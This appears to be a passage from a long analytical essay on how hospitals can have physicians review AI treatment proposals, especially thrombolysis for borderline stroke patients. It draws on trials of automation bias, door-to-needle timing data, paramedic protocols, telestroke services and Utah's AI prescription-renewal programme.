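A deferral rule only sends a doubtful case to a physician. The patient then depends on the physician to notice the error in a bad proposal and to approve a good one. In the earlier calculation for a borderline stroke patient, the physician caught 60% of wrong proposals and refused 10% of right ones. Both figures were invented, but experiments with written cases now give a rough idea of the real ones.

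### Planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues deliberately gave some physicians bad advice in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025. The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the suggestions unaltered, and the other half got suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions.

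The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the cases in the flawed group had no error. If physicians in that group did as well as the other group on the error-free cases, they correctly diagnosed only about 62% of the cases with errors. That is close to the invented 60%, but these physicians had more than twelve minutes per case, and some never looked at the bad advice.

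Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that bad information from any source has this effect. They have a point, because the trial compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, not with wrong advice from a colleague, so it can't show that physicians are more easily misled by AI than by people. But a hospital that requires sign-off relies on the physician to catch bad information, so her failure to catch the AI's mistakes matters even if she would also miss a colleague's.

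The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on breathing failure is better evidence of that, because clinicians made fewer correct treatment decisions with wrong AI predictions than they had made alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with serious errors planted in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

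The researchers tested the reminder and the light together, so nobody knows which one helped. The light also warns only of errors that the other models notice, so it may stay green if all three models have read the same wrong onset time.

### Wrong answers with good-looking sources

A physician who doubts a proposal can check its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how well this works. They had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

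Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). In all 31, the physician had been right before seeing CORA's answer. When CORA was right, the physicians ended up wrong about 10% of the time.

Physicians who had the right answer were much more likely to abandon it when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Physicians were right to give weight to citations, since CORA was more often correct when it had a supporting one.

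Answering a dermatology question is only roughly comparable to approving an AI's proposal in an emergency. But if physicians caught 34% of wrong thrombolysis proposals and refused 10% of right ones, asking a physician about the borderline stroke patient would gain about 13 days of healthy life instead of 39. Asking would be worthwhile only if the proposal had at least a 17% chance of being wrong, rather than at least about 10%.

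### Life-saving decisions against the clock

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to emergency conditions. The researchers recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers from six American health systems for an online experiment based on real cases of badly injured children. For each of 12 patients, participants listened to a spoken report of about a minute and a half, as a trauma team leader would, then had 30 seconds to decide which interventions the child needed. The researchers scored the decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery, and chose cases in which at least one of the two was hard.

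Some cases came without AI support. In others, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted abnormal ones. In a third set, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

Without support, participants got about 55% of the decisions right, hardly better than guessing between yes and no. Recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% (confidence interval 21% to 170%). The display alone raised them by 26%, though that increase could be due to chance. Neither kind of support slowed participants down.

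The experiment doesn't establish that recommendations work and summaries don't. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant, and participants often decided before any recommendation appeared. The answers they settled on during the report were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was coming and 55% when they had only the display, although the screens were identical up to then. Some participants changed their answers after seeing a recommendation, and those counted as later answers, which may explain part of the gap. Chance probably explains some of the rest.

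The recommendations rarely changed the providers' minds, and ignoring correct advice was a bigger risk than following wrong advice. In the 203 decisions where a correct recommendation appeared in time, providers switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times and kept a wrong answer they had already chosen 51 times. In the 71 decisions where a wrong recommendation appeared in time, they dropped a right answer only twice.

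Their comments were just as divided. Twelve said they had ignored the recommendations. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. If a resident like this is on duty at night, a hospital may get a less independent check than it gets from a senior surgeon by day.

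### Repairing a bad recommendation

The physicians in these experiments mostly accepted or rejected an answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), physicians could also follow the advice in part. The AI recommended combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

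The AI's advice was poor, and physicians who always followed it would have made the best choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw the advice made the best choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI, though this difference was not significant. They chose the AI's exact plan more often than unaided physicians did, and about as readily when it was bad as when it was good. But when it was bad, many chose a plan one step away from it, such as giving a little more fluid. Those plans were the best choice far more often than plans further away.

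A screen with only "approve" and "refuse" would prevent this kind of repair. A thrombolysis decision leaves less to adjust than a sepsis plan, but a physician might still want to answer "yes, if the rapid drug-level test is clear" or "no, send her for thrombectomy". A sign-off form should allow such answers.

Another group of physicians in the experiment saw treatments to avoid and chose the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment as one to avoid, they mostly avoided it. This is worrying for stroke care, where physicians may find it harder to overrule software that wrongly recommends against the drug than software that wrongly recommends it.

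### AI alone against physicians with AI

Physicians who check AI for errors may know less than it does. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and the physicians read the same records at three points and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

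| Share of patients with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, at triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was greatest at triage, where the records held the least information. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients out of 76. Fortune (2026) reports that both physicians specialized in internal medicine, so emergency physicians might have done better at triage. But o1 dates from 2024, and today's models are much stronger.

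Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency staff often have to decide how urgent a case is, where to send the patient and what to do immediately, and these decisions don't always require an exact diagnosis. But the study also used five written cases to test decisions about what to do next. An early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources and 41% for physicians using the older GPT-4.

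Physicians working with a good AI have rarely outperformed both physicians alone and the AI alone. In an early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians given access to GPT-4 barely improved, although GPT-4 alone did much better than they did. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists that trial with others that made the same comparison. The table adds the skin and sepsis experiments, with CORA's accuracy calculated from the published counts.

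| Test | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and next steps, five written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis among ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Best treatment, complex sepsis cases | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

Physicians with AI did better than physicians alone on every test, though sometimes only slightly. On tests where the AI alone did better than physicians alone, physicians with AI did worse than the AI, although the gap was tiny on treatment and next steps. Physicians with AI did better than the AI only on sepsis, where the AI alone did worse than physicians alone.

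### Can sign-off make a good system worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects its errors is likely to make care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they rely partly on a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. In that analysis, people who were better than the AI improved when they worked with it, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

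Requiring sign-off can lower accuracy when the software is very good. Suppose the software proposes the right treatment for 95 of 100 patients, and a physician catches errors and overrides right answers at the rates in the dermatology study. She would correct about two of the five wrong proposals and reject nearly ten of the right ones. If the software were right for only 75 patients, she would correct eight or nine wrong proposals and reject about eight right ones, leaving accuracy about the same. Sign-off could still help patients if the errors she caught were worse than the ones she made, as in the borderline stroke calculation.

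Physicians sometimes distrust good AI advice, as well as trusting bad advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, yet on average they did no better with its help, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made their readings worse. Rajpurkar proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

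His proposal addresses a weakness in Emanuel's argument: an AI can be better on average but worse on the patients physicians would be asked about. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, and by their estimate its recommendations were better overall than the doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and in patients for whom the suitable treatments varied widely. It did not shrink significantly in patients who were more severely ill. Better average performance therefore can't justify removing physician review from borderline cases, and extreme illness alone is a poor reason to require it.

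The American Medical Association's reply was less useful. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people wouldn't, but their preference doesn't show whether a physician or a model would give them better treatment.

### What the physician sees in the room

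A stronger reply is that written cases leave out most of what a physician notices. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the o1 study, told Narang (2026) that he examines patients, hears "the hesitation in their voices" and phones other people for information. He said models are good at reasoning about what a physician has already gathered but not at the rest of the investigation. Harrison adds in *AI in the Emergency Department* that o1 was not shown how breathless or frightened the patients looked.

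Like the AI, the physicians in the study didn't see the patients, so they lacked much of their usual advantage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would have done at the bedside, but it is quite informative about physicians who approve proposals from a screen. A physician who reads only the record that the software reads can't hear a patient hesitate or notice a bruise, and the o1 results suggest that the software may read the record better than she does.

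The bedside argument therefore supports requiring approval from a physician who goes to the patient or talks to someone there. It gives much less support to a rule that a physician can satisfy by tapping a phone. A physician may also approve from another building with the help of video and a nurse, which raises separate problems.

Harrison rightly asks "which human, in which loop, and with what authority". If a specialist finds a fresh bruise on the scalp of the woman on apixaban and this morning's tablet still in her pill box, the two findings support opposite decisions, and someone still has to choose between them, though with better information.

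### How to make the check independent

Having the physician decide before she sees the AI's answer, as is often suggested, protects her from being led, at least at first, and records what she thought. The evidence that it improves decisions is weak. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a custom AI. Some saw its opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first. Both groups did better than clinicians with their usual resources, by 9.9 and 6.8 percentage points respectively, and the difference between the two AI groups was not significant.

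The order affected the AI too. When it answered second, it was given the clinician's opinion and often copied it, despite instructions to reason independently. *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports that in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the clinician's from the AI, and the AI's from the clinician, until both are complete.

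Deciding first also tends to make people accept fewer recommendations, good and bad alike, according to earlier experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues cite. When a physician has to approve the software's recommendations, that helps only if the software is wrong fairly often. In another experiment they cite, people under time pressure who saw the recommendation first were faster and about equally accurate, but the participants were not medical experts. Deciding first may add little time in a real emergency, since trauma providers had often made up their minds before the report was over.

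Examining the patient has the best argument for it, but these trials provide no direct evidence because they all used written or simulated cases. Researchers could test it by randomising physicians to review the same proposals either at the bedside or from the record alone, then counting the errors each group caught.

Asking the physician to confirm one named fact is also untested as a form of sign-off, but it has some indirect support. The dermatologists answered a narrow question, whether a source supported CORA's answer. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found that one did, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. This evidence is limited because CORA had chosen the sources. For the woman on apixaban, the screen could instead ask "When did she last take it, and who told you?" and leave the box empty, because filling in the software's guess would encourage the physician to agree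 with it.

This kind of check is quick and relies on information the physician can get but the software can't. It will miss anything nobody thought to ask about, such as the bruise, so the form also needs a question about what the record leaves out.

Requiring a reason is the least proven design. It would help the hospital learn from refusals, but Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which eye doctors disliked having to justify their decisions because it added steps. It can also push physicians toward approving. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. To overrule the tool, she has to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk blame if the tool was right. If refusing takes two minutes of typing and approving takes one tap, tired physicians will approve more. Approving and refusing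 should take the same effort, and giving the one fact that decided the choice is probably enough for either.

### Loss of skill

All these results come from physicians who learned to make decisions without modern AI. A physician who spends years approving finished proposals may become worse at spotting bad ones. Emanuel and his co-authors cite evidence that this has already happened to endoscopists, the doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera, after they used AI during colonoscopies. They use this evidence to argue against keeping physicians in the loop, but it equally supports giving physicians enough real decisions to stay competent for as long as patients depend on them when the software fails.

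Working with AI may sometimes build skill rather than erode it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where clinicians wrote their own assessment and plan, and an AI tool then flagged possible mistakes in green, yellow or red. As clinicians used the tool, their first attempts drew fewer red flags. They seem to have learned from the corrections, which came within moments of doing their own thinking, though some of the improvement could also come from learning what the tool tends to flag. A physician who only approves an AI's recommendations can't learn this way, because they haven't made a first attempt for it to correct.

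Conditional oversight could also make physicians worse at judging hard cases, even if they review each one carefully. Suppose a physician used to make 40 thrombolysis decisions a year, and software now handles the clear cases and sends her the doubtful 15%. She now makes six decisions a year, all of them hard, and seldom sees the ordinary patients who taught her what a typical stroke looks like.

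Hospitals could have physicians review a sample of clear cases afterward and make their own decisions before seeing what the software did. They could also run timed drills with planted errors, like those in the trials by Qazi and colleagues, mixed with enough sound proposals that physicians could not score well by refusing everything. Each hospital could then measure how many errors its physicians catch and how many good proposals they refuse, and repeat the drills every year to see whether they are getting worse.

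## Getting approval within the minutes available

Even a physician who catches most errors can help a stroke patient only if she answers in time. Hospitals measure door-to-needle time, the minutes from a patient's arrival to the start of thrombolysis, and a physician's approval has to fit within those minutes.

### Where the minutes go

*Decomposing door-to-needle time* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used electronic time stamps to split the wait of 322 patients at a hospital in Dongyang, China, into four steps.

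| Step | Median minutes |
|---|---|
| Arrival to ordering the scan | 7 |
| Ordering the scan to finishing it | 9 |
| Finishing the scan to consent | 17 |
| Consent to the start of the drug | 4 |

The physician's decision falls in the 17 minutes between scan and consent. During that time a neurologist examines the patient again, looks at the scan and blood results, and talks to the family. This step varied the most in length, taking a median of 13 minutes for patients who got the drug within 45 minutes of arrival and 29 minutes for the others. Dropping the physician's approval would not save all of that time, because somebody would still have to explain the drug to the patient or family.

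The physician's seniority also matters. After adjustment for other differences, patients treated by senior physicians got the drug 7.6 minutes sooner than those treated by junior ones. The gap seemed widest outside daytime hours, when a request for approval is more likely to reach a junior physician.

The American Heart Association's targets leave less time than the Dongyang physicians took. Under the 30-minute goal in its *Phase III Target* (2019), the stroke team should be involved within 5 minutes of arrival and the scan read within 25, which leaves 5 minutes to decide and start the drug. The 45-minute goal leaves 10 minutes, and the 60-minute goal leaves 15.

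Many hospitals are slower than this. The goal is to treat 75% of patients within 45 minutes. In 2023, hospitals in Utah treated 87% within that time, but those in several other places treated fewer than half, according to state figures in the American Heart Association's *Target* (2025). In Colombia, the average door-to-needle time fell from 57 minutes in 2022 to 47 in early 2026, according to *The Quindío stroke network*.

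Software should ask for approval as soon as it detects a reason for doubt, even if it can't yet propose a treatment. If it waited for the scan result before asking, a five-minute wait for the physician's answer would use up all the time left under the 30-minute goal. Most of what a physician needs to check doesn't depend on the scan. Between minute 5 and minute 25, she could find out when the symptoms began, phone the family about the apixaban, and approve treatment on condition that the scan shows no bleeding.

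### Paramedics who treat heart attacks

Paramedics already give clot-dissolving drugs for a type of heart attack called STEMI, sometimes with a physician's approval and sometimes without. In STEMI, a blocked artery produces a characteristic pattern on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The best treatment is usually to open the artery with a catheter, but patients far from a suitable hospital may get the clot-dissolving drug tenecteplase in the ambulance. *Achieving the earliest possible reperfusion in patients with acute coronary syndrome* reports that in randomised trials, giving clot-dissolving drugs before arrival at hospital roughly halved the odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.46, confidence interval 0.23 to 0.93).

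Two largely rural regions of New Zealand, Northland and Hawke's Bay, tried both systems in turn. Until 2015, paramedics sent the ECG to a hospital, went through a checklist of contraindications with the patient and then phoned a physician, who approved or refused the drug. From May 2015 to May 2017, paramedics decided themselves whether to give it, under a written protocol.

| | Physician approved each case | Paramedics decided under a protocol |
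|---|---|---|
| Patients given the drug | 96 | 78 |
| Median time from first pain to drug | 87 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Drug given within 30 minutes of the ambulance crew's arrival | 28% | 93% |
| Patients who turned out not to need it | 6 | 3 |

One of the nine patients treated unnecessarily had complications from the drug, and a physician had approved that treatment. Significantly fewer patients died within 30 days when paramedics decided, but the difference was no longer significant at six months.

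Equipment problems, rather than physicians' deliberation, caused much of the 22-minute delay. An earlier audit in the same regions found that about a third of ECG transmissions had problems. For 28 of 124 patients, transmission failed completely and the paramedics could not give the drug in the ambulance, although no physician had refused it.

The new protocol was also stricter. It excluded people aged 85 or over and those with certain confusing ECG patterns, which may partly explain the lower death rate. Paramedics could give the drug only if the ECG machine's software also detected a STEMI, so New Zealand replaced the physician's approval with agreement between the paramedic and the software. The paramedics had also gained experience under the old system, so a new service might not do as well.

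Under the protocol, paramedics withheld the drug from 38 of the 116 patients they assessed. Of these, 28 had a contraindication, most often very high blood pressure, and all 28 really were having a STEMI. Some of them might have benefited from having a physician judge whether the risk was worth taking.

*National STEMI report* (Callejas, Fowden and colleagues, 2025) describes the conditional oversight that New Zealand now uses. Paramedics may treat by themselves if every answer on a safety checklist is "no", but must consult a doctor first if any answer is "yes" or "uncertain". In the year to June 2024, 302 patients got the drug in this way, a median of 22 minutes after the diagnosis. Callejas and colleagues think that consulting a doctor probably causes delay, but they can't measure it because the ambulance records don't distinguish consulted cases from the others. A hospital that introduces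 sign-off for AI should record when each request goes out, when the physician opens it and when she answers, so that it can measure the delay.

Remote physicians can also improve these decisions. *Prehospital 12-Lead ECG Teletransmission in Acute Coronary Syndromes* estimates that prehospital ECG readings miss up to one in five STEMIs. It also cites a pooled analysis, mostly of observational studies, in which sending the ECG ahead was associated with 47% lower odds of death. *Emergency management of patients with ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction in Eastern Austria* reports 62 cases in which ambulance physicians dropped a planned thrombolysis after phoning the heart centre and took the patient straight there for the catheter procedure instead. Staff at the centre presumably knew better than the ambulance physicians how soon they could take each patient.

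Stroke is harder than heart attack for both paramedics and software. An ambulance crew can record an ECG in minutes, but an ordinary ambulance has no scanner to rule out bleeding in the brain. Blood tests later show whether a patient had a heart attack, so an ambulance service can count its wrong treatments. A stroke service can't do this for borderline patients. The New Zealand results are therefore fairly good evidence for letting staff treat clear strokes under a standing order once a scan has ruled out bleeding, but weak evidence about borderline cases.

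### Specialists by video and in ambulances

Many small hospitals have no stroke specialist, so a neurologist elsewhere examines the patient by video, looks at the scan and advises the emergency team. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend this in the 2026 guideline. They cite trials in which decisions about who should get thrombolysis were more accurate with video consultations than with phone calls, although about the same share of patients got the drug. In these trials, the remote neurologists' readings of the scans agreed with an expert panel's 95.4% of the time.

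Consulting a remote specialist doesn't seem to slow treatment. In the studies that Prabhakaran and colleagues review, hospitals with video consultation gave the drug as fast as other hospitals or faster. One review of 1,863 patients found similar rates of symptomatic intracranial hemorrhage, independence and death whether the neurologist was remote or at the bedside. Hospitals that set up such a service may have improved in other ways too, so some of the benefit may not come from the video link.

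These specialists see the patient move and can ask the family questions, so they are a better model for sign-off than a physician who only reads the record before approving a finished proposal.

A mobile stroke unit brings the decision even closer to the patient. It is an ambulance with a CT scanner and a neurologist, either on board or connected by video. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that in two trials, B_PROUD in Berlin and BEST-MSU in the United States, patients received thrombolysis faster and recovered better than those served by ordinary ambulances. They had no more sICH, and the crews treated no more people who turned out not to have had a stroke. Neither trial tested treatment without a specialist, but both show that a hospital service can keep the specialist's decision and still treat patients much sooner by saving time on the journey.

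Staff can use travel time for the review even when the ambulance has no scanner. The University of Cincinnati's *How artificial intelligence is offering new hope for stroke patients in Alaska*, from December 2026, describes clinicians who use AI to analyse scans while patients travel to a larger hospital, a journey that can take hours. Joseph Broderick, a stroke specialist at the university, thinks a doctor should still look at the images, because movement in the scanner can spoil the data. A doctor can check them during the flight without delaying treatment.

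Remote specialists can become a bottleneck, though. In Germany, emergency physicians guide ambulance crews by video, and the number of calls is growing. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned AI system that would suggest diagnoses, drugs and hospitals to these physicians, who would still make every decision. If the system shortened calls, each physician could answer more of them. Members of the public surveyed about the idea were moderately accepting, with an average score of 2.9 out of 4, but the survey did not cover an AI that decides alone.

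### Conditional approval at Providence

The American hospital group Providence has a rule for human staff that an AI system could follow almost unchanged. *Updated AHA/ASA guidelines for Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) tells clinicians in one Providence region how to apply the new guideline. Providence now considers thrombolysis for selected patients up to 24 hours after they were last known to be well. These patients need a perfusion scan, and their doctors decide together with an on-call or remote neurologist. Providence also calls neurology consultation "essential" for patients on a DOAC, such as the woman on apixaban.

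Staff can usually check for both triggers early, so they know whom to call before the decision is due. Providence also left its alarm procedure unchanged. Staff still activate a "Code Stroke" for everyone with stroke symptoms who was well at some point in the past 24 hours, whether or not the case later proves difficult.

Consultation probably delays treatment little for patients who arrive late, because they have to wait for the extra scan anyway. In Dongyang, patients whose treatment depended on such imaging got the drug about 32 minutes later than others, although this group had only 19 patients. A neurologist could study the patient's history during that wait. A patient on apixaban who arrives an hour after onset needs only the ordinary scan, which leaves less time to consult, so staff should call the neurologist as soon as they see the medication list.

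Most British teams in the SAMueL model would not treat the patient with a mild stroke and an estimated onset time, but Providence's two triggers would miss that patient. The notice also sets no time limit for the neurologist's answer and gives staff no instructions for when none comes. Software needs an explicit instruction for that case, whereas experienced staff will find someone else to ask.

### Why later review doesn't suit a stroke

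Google has tested a system that lets physicians review cases at a time that suits them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, which interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. After the interview, it writes a case summary and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician later reads both, edits them if necessary, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

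Actors played 60 patients. Each case went to g-AMIE, to an early-career physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all barred from giving advice. The supervising physicians did not know who had conducted each interview.

| Who interviewed the patient | Leading diagnosis right | Message authorised, with or without edits |
|---|---|---|
| g-AMIE | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 63.3% | 93.3% |
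| Early-career physicians | 53.3% | 80.0% |

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. But their edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of g-AMIE's cases, and other experts rated the final decision appropriate in only half of its cases. The human interviewers compared with g-AMIE were working under unfamiliar rules, so the comparison probably underestimates them.

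This arrangement saves the physician's time by making the patient wait, which is reasonable for a rash or a cough. If a physician instead checked a queue of stroke proposals every half hour, patients would wait 15 minutes on average before she opened their case, and each would lose about 27 days of healthy life by the earlier estimate. If she then had another question, they would have to wait again. Many stroke patients also can't type or speak clearly enough for a text interview.

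An emergency department could still use such a summary. If software has already gathered the onset time, medication list and scan result in one place, a physician who is immediately available can spend her few minutes checking whichever fact is in doubt.

### Four ways to shorten or limit the wait

Hospitals can combine several arrangements to keep patients from waiting too long for an answer.

| Arrangement | When the physician decides | What happens if nobody answers |
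|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Before the patient arrives | Staff treat anyone who meets the criteria |
| Preparing the drug during the request | While staff fill the syringe | The syringe stays unused |
| Veto window | During a countdown | The patient gets the drug |
| Escalation to a second physician | After the first has failed to reply | The patient waits until the second replies or a further rule applies |

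With a standing order, a clear case can be treated without waiting for a physician to respond. A physician has already approved the criteria, software can check whether the patient meets them, and a nurse can confirm the facts at the bedside before injecting the drug. However, a mistake in the criteria affects every patient. The order also doesn't cover patients outside the criteria, such as the 28 in New Zealand who had contraindications.

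Preparing the drug early is cheap and fairly safe, because staff can discard the dose if the physician refuses. Wei and colleagues list this among the measures hospitals already use. But the median time from consent to injection in Dongyang was only 4 minutes, so early preparation can't save a typical patient more than that. It also doesn't help a patient whose physician never replies.

A veto window limits the wait, but it isn't necessarily faster than sign-off. If a physician approves after one minute, treatment can start then, whereas a five-minute veto window delays it by five minutes unless she can end the window early. A bigger problem is that silence could mean she agreed or never saw the message.

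Suppose software proposes the drug for 200 borderline patients and is wrong about 50 of them. The physician sees half of the proposals within five minutes and catches 60% of the wrong ones she sees. With a veto window, she stops 15 wrong injections and the other 35 go ahead. With sign-off, only 10 wrong injections go ahead, but 75 patients who should have the drug are still waiting because nobody has looked at their cases. The hospital can reduce both harms by having her see more of the proposals in time. For instance, it could start the countdown only after she confirms she has opened the case, and call someone else if she doesn't.

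Escalating unanswered requests to a second physician makes timely approval more likely. If each physician has an 80% chance of answering within three minutes, and the system calls the second when the first doesn't answer, 96% of requests get an answer within six minutes. Calling both at once would get the same share answered within three minutes, but would interrupt two people every time. These figures hold only if the two physicians' chances of answering are independent. If both work in the same emergency department and a bus crash fills it, neither may answer, so the second should be somewhere else, such as a remote stroke service. Even then, 4% of requests go unanswered, and the hospital has to decide in advance what happens to those patients.

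### The safe default when nobody answers

For a defibrillator, the safe default is to shock. In the earlier example, about 98% of the shocks an AED advised would be right. People in ventricular fibrillation will almost certainly die without a shock, and few would survive waiting for a second physician.

Stroke medicine also has a default of this kind, but only for consent. The guideline lets doctors treat an otherwise eligible patient when nobody can give it. The daughter of the woman on apixaban could consent and might know whether her mother took this morning's tablet. When she doesn't answer the phone, the doctors can proceed without consent, but they still won't know about the tablet.

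The right default is less obvious for a borderline patient. In the earlier calculation, the proposal to treat had a 75% chance of being right. At that figure, giving the drug when nobody answered would still gain such patients an average of 50 days of healthy life each, so leaving them untreated isn't automatically the cautious choice. But if the software were slightly overconfident and the true chance were 65%, they would lose an average of 10 days each. Nobody has measured these chances well enough to know whether treating a given patient by default would be expected to help or harm.

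Holding the drug for a few minutes is still the better default for these patients, because it gives a physician the chance to decide before tenecteplase is injected, which can't be undone. The hold needs a time limit, because otherwise the treatment window could close with the patient untreated even though nobody had decided against treating her. When the limit passes, the software should hand the decision to the most senior clinician at the bedside, with a clear note of what remains unconfirmed. The hospital should set the limit well below the 37 minutes at which asking for approval stopped being worthwhile in the calculation, and shorten it further for patients near the end of the treatment window.

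## Who the law allows to decide, and who answers for harm

If no physician answers in time and the decision passes to the most senior clinician at the bedside, that clinician needs legal authority to order the drug. In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A nurse who cannot prescribe may inject tenecteplase on a physician's order or under a standing order, but may not decide alone to give it to a patient who does not meet the standing order's criteria.

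Software has no licence, but it can probably check whether a patient meets the criteria in a standing order, because a physician has already decided to treat patients who meet them. If it ordered the drug for the woman on apixaban without a physician's approval, it would be doing something the law reserves for licensed people. Utah has begun to make exceptions to that rule, though not for emergencies.

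### Utah's refill programme

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test a product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The service opened to patients in January 2026. The chatbot verifies the patient's identity, looks up the latest prescription in a pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines and new illnesses. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The original drug list includes apixaban, so the woman in the example could have asked the chatbot to renew her prescription.

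Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's licensing division promises not to take action against Doctronic for prescribing without a licence. It also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. A harmed patient can still sue.

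The programme has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews and signs off each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go to the pharmacy without sign-off, and a physician reviews each one afterwards. From then on, physicians review only 5 to 10% of renewals each month, also afterwards.

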